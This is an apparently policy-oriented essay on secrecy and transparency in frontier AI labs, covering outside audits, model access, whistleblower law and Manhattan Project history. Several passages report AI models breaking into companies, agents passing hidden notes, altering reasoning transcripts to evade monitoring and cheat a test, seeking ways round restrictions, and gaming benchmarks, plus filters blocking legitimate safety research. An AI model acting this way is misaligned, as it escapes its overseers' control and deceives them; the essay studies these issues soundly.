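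In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe had indeed been low in July, when the report's coverage ended, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, so their agreement is less reassuring about later models.

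METR described the review as relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote. It did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Even so, the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

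A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covered the August report's section on automated research. The reviewers had much more material this time, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. The review again agreed that the risk had been low, but METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both reviews used material that the public could not see, but they covered different subjects, so comparing them is not a fair test of what deeper access adds.

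Preparing material for an outside reviewer can also expose a company's mistakes. Anthropic's July scan, which found three break-ins by its models, had missed a batch of test transcripts. The company found them in August while assembling material for METR, and they showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out another break-in in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

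### What insiders see first

Sometimes only a lab's own staff can notice a fault. In July 2026 OpenAI described problems with a model that it had used internally for long, open-ended tasks, including the mathematical work that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that pre-deployment tests had missed behaviour that appeared once staff started using the model. Earlier models had tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way round it.

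OpenAI paused use of the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also rebuilt its monitoring to follow whole sessions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new controls caught far more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI considered the incidents they missed low-severity. It then restored limited access.

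The episode is evidence for trusting insiders. An outside evaluator with a week and some simulations would probably have missed these faults, because they emerged over long stretches of real work. Even AL3 access might not have been enough, because it covers the model and the lab's documents but doesn't include watching the model do its job. But OpenAI's staff noticed the faults because they could observe the model in use, and an outsider who could also observe it could have noticed them too. METR tried something closer to this in a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

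### The model access gap

Outside researchers study frontier models, but they also use them as tools to do their own research faster. The model access gap is the difference between the models that lab employees can use and those available to outside safety researchers. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, describes five causes and ranks them by how severe they are likely to be:

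1. The lab never releases its best models, or gives them only to selected partners.
2. It releases them, but months after its own staff began using them.
3. The public version has safeguards that refuse requests which the internal version would accept.
4. Prices and usage limits stop outsiders from running a model as heavily as insiders do.
5. Employees can fine-tune a model for their own tasks and outsiders cannot.

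In late June 2026, while government restrictions were keeping the strongest models from the public, Nardo thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that no later generation would be widely available. Labs have since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so this has not happened so far.

The second cause gets worse as AI progress speeds up, because a three-month delay then covers more progress. Nardo illustrates this with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In its output for February 2029, a lab's best internal AI speeds up software research 84-fold, an AI from three months earlier 9-fold, and one from six months earlier 3.3-fold. These figures are projections, not measurements, and depend on the model's assumptions. Nardo expects them to overstate the gap, because outsiders mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software research.

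Nardo did not expect safeguards to be a significant problem, having seen no complaints from outside safety researchers. Several then complained in the comments. One said that filters against hacking had recently been a huge issue for their work on AI control, which develops ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned. A researcher at the think tank Forethought used Claude Fable for about five days to review documents and think through strategy questions, and found that it blocked the work reasonably often. Another commenter said that Apollo did not have access to Fable without its strict filter on AI research. By contrast, OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such restrictions for its pre-release evaluation.

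This evidence is a handful of comments from the weeks around Fable's release, and filters change. But the blocks don't protect model weights, and they affected people trying to make AI safer, a group small enough for a lab to make exceptions.

The same discussion showed that evaluators do not always say what access they have. A METR employee was unsure how much they could share. Another participant defended keeping quiet, arguing that labs would be more willing to grant special access if it did not bring them many requests from other groups. Casper and colleagues take the opposite position, which is stronger because nobody can interpret an audit's results without knowing what the auditors could see.

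### How far academic review reaches

Unreleased AI systems get very little academic peer review or independent replication. Academics have historically evaluated models whose weights, data and methods are public. Some of what they learn carries over to closed models. For example, researchers used an open model to develop some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. But studying an open model cannot show whether a particular unreleased one is scheming.

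Academics can also test closed models after release, but with the same access as any customer, which is less than AL1. By the time a journal has reviewed their paper, the lab has usually moved on to a newer model. Apollo's list of evaluations runs from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in eleven months. Informal access to unreleased models has also become harder to get. One of Nardo's commenters said that in about 2023 an outsider could get the raw version of GPT-4, before its final training, by sending a Slack message. Another said that access to a non-public model might now require government approval.

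That leaves reviews like METR's, which resemble a financial audit more than peer review. The lab and the reviewer agree on the terms, and other researchers cannot check the reviewer's work against the confidential data. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for audits. Financial auditors can apply accounting rules, but AI companies don't make standard safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Even a good score on an alignment benchmark is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned to game the benchmark during training. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on judgments that outsiders cannot examine.

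## The argument that secret development makes undetected misalignment likelier

Cotra's complaint concerns audits that labs agree to. In the April 2025 post for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo considered a lab that lets in almost nobody. He thought there was a good chance that AGI would arrive before 2030. He reasoned about its arrival in five steps:

1. The lab will keep the system secret for some months. Its leaders will fear a public backlash, rivals racing harder, and a government that might shut them down.
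2. Only a few teams will know what the system can do, so a few dozen people will have the job of making it trustworthy and of finding out whether it is.
3. A similarly small group, made up of company leaders and a few people from the executive branch, will read the reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The group will want to believe that it has not been taking huge risks.
4. Some alignment failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and correcting them. Hurried development, with AI doing much of the work, will probably produce at least a few.
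5. The most likely outcome is therefore a misaligned system, more capable than people, that the people in charge believe is aligned.

Kokotajlo explained the fourth step by comparing AI with rockets. SpaceX simulates its rockets in detail using well-understood physics, but prototypes still blow up, and the engineers then correct the simulation and try again. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting which aims training will give a model, and they cannot reliably measure those aims afterwards. If the model also hides that its aims are wrong, nobody learns that it needs correcting.

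The argument concludes that hidden misalignment will probably occur and that secrecy makes it likelier. The second claim could be true even if hidden misalignment turns out to be rare, because it requires only that outsiders would catch some faults that insiders miss. If outsiders would miss all the same faults, ending secrecy would not help, however common those faults were.

### How long labs keep a capability to themselves

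Kokotajlo guessed that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard about it, and he expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep their secret for longer. Most of the known gaps are shorter. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on 7 April.

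Labs have also announced the capabilities of models they have not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. So far, labs have not hidden their advances as thoroughly as Kokotajlo feared. But a proof shows that a model is capable and gives little evidence of whether it is trustworthy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that policymakers and the public know particularly little about how companies safeguard and evaluate the systems they use internally.

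The gap could still widen. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected a public release. Interviewees also named pressures against secrecy: the need for revenue, employees leaking milestones, and a culture of boasting about capabilities, which the Riemann announcement suggests still exists.

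In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives a fuller account of the incentives. He notes that a public release takes a great deal of work, such as building filters, interfaces and secure arrangements with cloud companies, and none of it helps a lab build its next model. Releases may also provoke a public or government reaction if each one threatens more jobs. Meanwhile, the labs depend less on outside customers. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes Patel citing a leaked investor letter that put Anthropic's own use at about a third of all Claude usage, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026.

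### Whether more people would find a fault that hides

Kokotajlo's "few dozen people" no longer accurately describes who does the checking. Outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research now review some frontier models, and inside the labs, AI systems do most of the monitoring. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use the companies' own reports to calculate how much of it people do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people see about 0.0001% of all transcripts or less. People are therefore unlikely to see a fault that the monitors miss.

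Models have already concealed misconduct in a lab's real systems, as Kokotajlo's fourth step requires. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents passed notes to one another for months before they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag what they were doing. Sam Manning, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said the agents had tried to hide their actions and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. They were trying to cheat on a test, so the episode is not evidence of a lasting hidden aim.

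It is less clear that a larger group would do better. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish models in normal use from models deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". The researchers knew which models were misaligned, but the tests still didn't detect it. More people running the same tests would have missed it too.

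Extra people are useful when they bring ideas that the insiders lack. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (July 2026) gives a small example from working on METR's study of AI agents inside four companies. For months, while the companies decided what to redact, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to more of its peers, "a whole host of new considerations and framings" emerged. The companies' terms also limited what METR could investigate. METR had to connect each question to misalignment in advance, so it could not ask a lab to describe its training process in detail and then follow up on anything odd.

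In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and computer security researchers have since come to rely on publishing designs and inviting people to attack them. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) recommends that AI developers learn from this experience. It also reports that openness improves security only if people study the code and the developers fix what they find, and that the people who benefit from open software often have little incentive to maintain it.

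Another weakness of the comparison with software is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a flaw in a program stays the same while people look for it. Experience in computer security therefore gives stronger support for opening up the parts of a lab's work that do not react to inspection, such as its monitoring software, test designs and safety case, than for letting large numbers of people question the model.

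### Whether insiders are too hopeful

The third step depends on the motives of the people who judge the warnings, and the evidence from 2026 complicates it. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could safely be released. Some insiders thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried people are probably more willing to talk to a reporter, so we can't tell from the story how common these views are. Still, the story makes it unlikely that nearly all employees are optimists.

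Kokotajlo's claim, however, is about the decision-makers, and several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. The companies' public statements do not sound complacent. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and pointed out that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

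The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements, and they are less reassuring. OpenAI acknowledged that it had intentionally left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring that covers public versions when they broke into three companies. Alan Chan, another GovAI researcher, told reporters in September that the safety tests labs publish may not reflect how they actually use their models. Chan and Manning had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, so they are not hostile outsiders.

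The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before deploying it widely within the company. It also recommended ending the leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. That power is an example of what worried Kokotajlo, because it lets people with a stake in going faster set a warning aside.

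Outsiders have different incentives from employees. Cotra argues that they would suffer as much from a catastrophe but gain much less from rapid progress. Their independence is limited, though, because evaluators rely on companies to let them in voluntarily. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) says "you have to stay on their good side". Some outsiders may instead lean towards alarm, since a safety researcher who finds nothing has less to publish. METR's reviews show no strong lean of this kind, since METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic that the current risk is low while criticising the company's reasons.

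On balance, insiders seem better informed than outsiders and more worried than Kokotajlo expected, but the most worried among them do not make the decisions. Outsiders could therefore contribute more by examining the reasons for a decision than by repeating the search for faults, since a lab's own staff watch the model at work every day and so have an advantage in finding them.

### What Kokotajlo would have labs publish

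Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for safety because it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that the race was happening anyway, and in 2025 he proposed a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing:

- Chief executives publicly promise not to develop AGI in secret.
- Once a lab's models reach agreed scores on certain tests, the lab posts its best internal results on every important measure of capability.
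- The lab publishes a safety case, keeps it up to date, and invites public comment. Employees may criticise it in public without asking the company first.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get monitored access, over the internet, to every model the lab is still using internally. They use it to attack the models and to do alignment research.
- The weights stay secret.

The proposal would make capability levels and safety evidence public, let outsiders use the model without copying it, and keep training methods mostly inside the lab. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes the reporting in more detail, covering what the models can do, how the lab uses them, what safeguards it has, and who is responsible. The reporting would include models already on sale if the lab also uses them for sensitive internal work, which a rule limited to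 unreleased models would miss.

California and New York already require frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws give developers much discretion over what the reports contain. The reports are therefore a weaker version of Kokotajlo's safety case, and neither law requires a lab to give ten thousand researchers access.

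Kokotajlo claimed that his measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, a range that is plausible as a headcount. If 30 insiders are checking a model, which is within his estimate of a few dozen, adding ten thousand outsiders would make the group more than 300 times larger. If each outsider spent only 5% of a working week on the problem, together they would equal 500 full-time researchers, about 17 times the original team.

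But headcount is a poor measure of research effort in 2026. Anthropic reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work for it at any one time in August, so most of the labour inside a lab is no longer human. Outsiders with older models and tight usage limits could not match that. Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* suggests that giving outside organisations the same models as insiders might be worth more than increasing their staff tenfold. The agents are less useful for Kokotajlo's main question, whether a model is misaligned, because a lab can't settle that by asking thousands of copies of the model.

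The kind of access researchers have matters more than either number. The ten thousand researchers in Kokotajlo's proposal would use the models over the internet. If they could only ask questions and read the answers, they would have roughly AL1 access, the level least suited to finding a fault that the model hides. The proposal would work much better if some of the researchers could also retrain the models and examine their internal activity.

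Kokotajlo's later proposal goes that far. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together and let each other see all AI research. As Cotra summarises the rule, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment any AI researcher can run, including further training. The weights would remain locked away, even from the labs' own researchers. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published in August, Kokotajlo called this "total research transparency" the plan's second principle, after buying time.

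The project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares it with three alternatives:

| Option | Would it protect methods to the SL5 standard? | Could labs train new models? | How well informed would public debate about safety cases be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | No | Yes | Very |
| Filtered transparency, with redactions | Partly, depending on the redactions | Yes | Depends on the redactions |
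| Algorithmic security, with methods kept secret | Maybe | Yes | Poorly |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | No new methods to protect | No | No new safety cases to debate |

Total transparency would reveal training methods, which the 2025 compromise does not and which Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. Cotra would welcome total transparency, but says it would eliminate nearly all of the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and a large part of the United States' lead over China. A deal that binds both countries would make losing that lead less dangerous, but without one, the plan would amount to giving the methods away.

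Patel's proposal, which needs no treaty, would bar a lab from using a model to help build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a lab that does not trust its safeguards enough for a public release should not trust the model with the far more dangerous job of designing the next one. The released version could refuse to do AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for that work. AdamYedidia finds most of this convincing but doubts that a trouble-free release would be strong evidence that a model is safe to build its successor. The doubt is reasonable, since a scheming model would have good reason to behave well for those 90 days.

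### What openness would give away

Publishing capability results could help rivals by pointing them to a fruitful line of research, as results from the first reasoning models did. It could also help them raise money, since a company seeking billions for data centres could show investors a rival's published scores as evidence that the spending pays off. Both effects would be largest for the most striking results, which are the ones the public most needs to know about.

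Kokotajlo answers that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever the labs announce. This was easier to believe in 2025. By September 2026, as Cotra notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. A company that has slowed down would have a reason to speed up again if a rival announced a major advance. Publicity might instead alarm legislators enough to slow every lab at once, but nobody can be confident which effect would be stronger.

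Broad access also increases the risk of misuse. If each of ten thousand research accounts had a one in a thousand chance per year of falling into the wrong hands (an invented figure), about ten would do so every year. The lab could monitor the accounts and block dangerous requests, and ten thousand researchers are far easier to watch than a billion customers. But strict filters hinder safety research, as outside researchers complained when Fable was released, and loose filters would let an intruder do more. The lab could still cut off an intruder's access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

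Readers discussing *AI 2040 Plan A* raised further objections to total research transparency. One pointed out that newly published techniques might make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall, dangerously capable. Another observed that the plan is nearly the opposite of securing labs against hackers, and that it can't be undone. A government can relax secrecy later, but it can't take back a method that rivals have already learned. These objections have less force against the 2025 compromise, which would publish results and safety arguments but few methods.

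Kokotajlo's most general reply is that rival states will learn most of this anyway. He expects the Chinese government to follow an American AGI project through spying and hacking even if the American public knows nothing about it, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. On this view, publishing a lab's capabilities would tell China little that it doesn't already know, and what it learned from a published safety case would not help it race.

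The point about safety cases is the stronger one, because an argument that a model is safe enough to use is of little help to anyone trying to build a better model, whether or not they could have stolen the argument. The point about capabilities depends on how well the labs protect themselves. Lockdown is supposed to stop Chinese intelligence from learning what the labs are doing, and the better it worked, the more a public announcement would reveal. Kokotajlo is probably still right about capability levels, since many employees know them and can pass them on in a sentence, but his argument would be weaker for methods.

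The reply is weakest for rivals that are not major powers. Competing companies have the chips, engineers and data to act on a disclosure, but no intelligence services. Cotra, who wants labs to publish more, observes that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult, so companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. That is a good reason to publish safety methods, but it also means that competitors would learn things from capability disclosures that they might not otherwise have found out for months.

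Smaller states with weaker spy agencies would also learn something new, though few have enough computing power to make much use of it. Criminals could do little with a table of scores or a safety case, because they have no data centres in which to train a frontier model. They would gain from access to one of the ten thousand accounts, and the claim that they would find out anyway does not apply to that access. A gang that could never steal the model might still be able to trick or bribe one researcher into letting it use the model for an afternoon.

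## What legislators, employees and the public can learn

Kokotajlo's 2025 compromise was meant both to help find faults in models and to let the public watch and criticise the people who decide what to do about them. The second aim is accountability, which exists when someone can demand reasons for a decision and impose consequences if the reasons are bad. An evaluator such as METR can show that a lab's argument is weak, but it cannot fine the lab or block a release. Congress could do both by passing a law, but a senator cannot tell from a hearing whether a model is scheming. Lockdown may do much of its damage by stopping what the experts know from reaching anyone with power.

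### Five channels

| Channel | Private lab | Lab under government access limits | Classified project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative oversight | Committees can question executives and staff in public, and subpoena them | Committees can question officials too, but the rules themselves may be secret | A few members and cleared staff get briefings they may not repeat |
| Courts and regulators | Lawsuits and official demands can force out internal documents | The company can challenge an order; outsiders often have no standing to sue | The government can ask a judge to exclude evidence, or end a case, to protect state secrets |
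| Press | Employees who talk risk dismissal and a lawsuit | The same, plus prison for leaking anything classified | Employees who talk risk prison |
| Information requests | None: the federal law covers agencies, not companies | Agency records, with exemptions for national security and business secrets | Agencies can withhold all classified records |
| Whistleblowers | Some legal protection for reports to officials | The same for company information | Protection only for reports to certain cleared officials |

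None of these channels guarantees disclosure, even at a private lab. The majority party usually controls subpoenas in Congress, so minority members can ask questions but can seldom compel answers.

### A request for the government's own rules

The fourth row suggests that government involvement could leave the public better informed, since agencies have to answer information requests and companies don't. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, tested this on 7 August by requesting records of the framework for reviewing frontier models, which the administration had declined to publish. It sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the nonprofit's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which products companies could release and which customers could use them, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts.

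The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they showed very little of the framework. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the administration refused to hand over the key documents, despite a September agreement between the two sides (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

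Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages. One was the seven-page framework, and 28 were messages telling labs which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government said that releasing classified material could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds.

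Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A published capability threshold might help a company stay just under it, and hackers could use a list of partners to choose targets. But without that list, nobody outside can tell whether the partners include any independent safety researchers. The government identified the last record, a draft executive order, as the one covering its legal authority for the framework. It withheld the draft to protect legal advice and internal deliberation, without invoking national security. Knowing the legal basis for a rule would not help anyone steal a model, and a court or legislator needs to know it before deciding whether the rule is lawful.

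In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Democrats in Congress were still asking for its release in October.

### Employees who speak up

Employees of private labs have had more success in getting legislators' attention. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could escape human control. Within days, lawmakers were calling for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). One House Democrat wanted Congress to "act with urgency" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). The speaker of New York City's council then asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies. Coxon could go public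 without an official's permission, but former staff of a classified project usually have to submit what they write about it for government review.

A dispute at OpenAI involves an employee whose job included talking to outsiders. Around 1 October the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

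OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no details. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in.

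The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking to The Information concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They feared the company would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also reports their separate explanations. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

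Nobody has published documents that would settle the matter. The accusation Wang describes doesn't involve METR, so the researchers' statements don't point to a common cause. The case doesn't prove that OpenAI punished staff for helping an auditor. But the effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right, because most of them can't know either. Employees who answer an auditor's questions must often judge what is too sensitive to share, and after an unexplained dismissal the safest choice is to share less.

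### What whistleblower law covers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) named whistleblower protection as a key way to learn more about AI companies, along with outside evaluation and public reporting. California adopted much of this approach in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and certain colleagues within the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports.

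SB 53 does not protect employees who take confidential information to a reporter or to an evaluator such as METR. If Korbak did tell METR more than OpenAI allowed, the law would probably not have helped him. The threshold for protection is also high, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An employee who notices that a model behaves better when a situation looks like a test may have trouble showing that the danger is specific enough. The public will see little of what employees report, because the law exempts those reports from California's public records act.

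Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report certain concerns to regulators, to Congress or within their company. These include a lab's failure to respond to a serious public danger and security weaknesses that could let a foreign state steal the technology. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. The bill does not appear to have become law.

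Since 2016, federal law has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This may not protect someone who reports a misaligned model, because deploying one may not violate any law. Someone who goes to the press has no such immunity and usually faces dismissal and a lawsuit.

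The rules for classified information are much harsher. Unauthorised disclosure can bring up to ten years in prison, and American courts have not let defendants argue that the public needed to know. The lawful route for staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies is to complain to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. The complaint must concern something serious, and the law excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". A researcher's complaint that a safety case is too weak might be dismissed on that ground.

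An agency can also end someone's career by withdrawing their clearance. Doing so as a reprisal is illegal, but courts have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling. Which of these procedures would apply to a classified AI project depends on the department in charge.

### Who knew about the Manhattan Project

In the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo asserts that the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, managed to hide from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He adds that one reason for hiding from Congress was fear that it would cut off the money.

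In the early years of the Manhattan Project, the Army hid the cost in its general budget. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was investigating waste in war spending, asked about one of the project's plants. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, asked him to drop the matter, and he did. By early 1944 the sums had become too large to hide without help. In February Stimson and two colleagues briefed three leaders of the House, including the Speaker. Four senators received a similar briefing in June. The leaders agreed to get the money approved without explaining it to their colleagues. In May 1945 five members of the House committee that approves spending toured the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

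That is about a dozen of the 531 members of Congress, or roughly 2%. Truman wasn't one of them, and he received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

Soviet intelligence knew far more, and had reports on Britain's bomb research by late 1941. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who moved to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1944, gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, including its dimensions. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, had independently passed on information about the design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the American one. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

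So Kokotajlo exaggerates slightly, since the people who controlled the money did know that the project existed. They had power over it but almost no means of judging it, because they saw no design documents and could not ask an independent scientist. Rivals might find a modern project harder to penetrate. Fuchs and Hall acted out of political sympathy while the Soviet Union was a wartime ally, and a modern project might vet its staff better. Germany and Japan seem to have learned little, so the history does not show that secrecy always fails against rivals. It does show that a project can keep a secret from its own legislature, which obeys the rules, more easily than from a foreign power.

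The project's scientists could not reach people with power either. In July 1945 about 70 of them at the Chicago laboratory signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly announced surrender terms. They sent it through official channels, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it back until it was too late to matter. Truman apparently never saw it. When Szilard wanted to publish it after the war, the Army told him it was secret.

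### A committee with clearances

Congress tried to avoid a repeat of this arrangement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of whom could belong to the same party. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Members and staff saw secret material, and the committee could write legislation. It later gained a say over the Commission's budget. On paper, these powers were much stronger than any legislators had during the war, and they met the definition of accountability because the committee could demand reasons and withhold money.

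Critics charged that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became a promoter of the programme it was supposed to oversee. In late 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, and its staff director, William Borden, lobbied hard for the bomb, and Truman approved it in January 1950. Borden later wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. In 1954 the Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing partly about his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Over the following decades the committee also promoted nuclear submarines and civilian reactors.

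The charge is fair, though the committee did not simply approve whatever the Commission wanted. It often criticised the Commission, but usually for moving too slowly, which made it a better check on delay than on danger. The legislators who joined tended to favour nuclear technology, and secrecy meant that few others knew enough to contradict them. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, after public criticism of nuclear power had grown and other committees had begun to claim its work.

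### Power in a few hands

Kokotajlo would object to secrecy even if the AI were perfectly aligned, because a few company leaders and officials would control systems more capable than any person and could instruct them to help take over the government. He also describes smaller temptations. For example, leaders who feared prosecution for earlier reckless decisions might ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

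Supporters of a government project can reply that voters chose the president and Congress but not a lab's chief executive. On this view, elected officials with clearances provide accountability, and do so more legitimately than a nonprofit evaluator or a newspaper. OpenAI takes a similar position on national security agencies' secret use of AI. Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) argues that overseeing the government is the responsibility of elected officials and public institutions. The company promised them $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its models, and said that the findings would remain available only to authorised officials.

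The reply works better for Congress than for the president. Kokotajlo expects a project's leaders to tell the president early, because a president who already knows the secret will see a whistleblower as a traitor, while one who learns it from a whistleblower might shut the project down. The president would then be part of the small group that needs watching. Inspectors general offer limited help, because a president can remove them, as Donald Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

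Cleared legislators are independent of the president, but they may be unable to judge what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller was briefed on a secret surveillance programme and was not allowed to discuss it with staff or lawyers. He wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate it. A committee with its own cleared AI researchers would avoid that problem. The Joint Committee had an expert staff, but its failing was that it wanted the programme it oversaw to succeed. Congress could reduce that risk by giving some seats to members who had opposed the project and by letting the committee's scientists publish an unclassified dissent.

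## Classified programmes in which secrecy hid dangers

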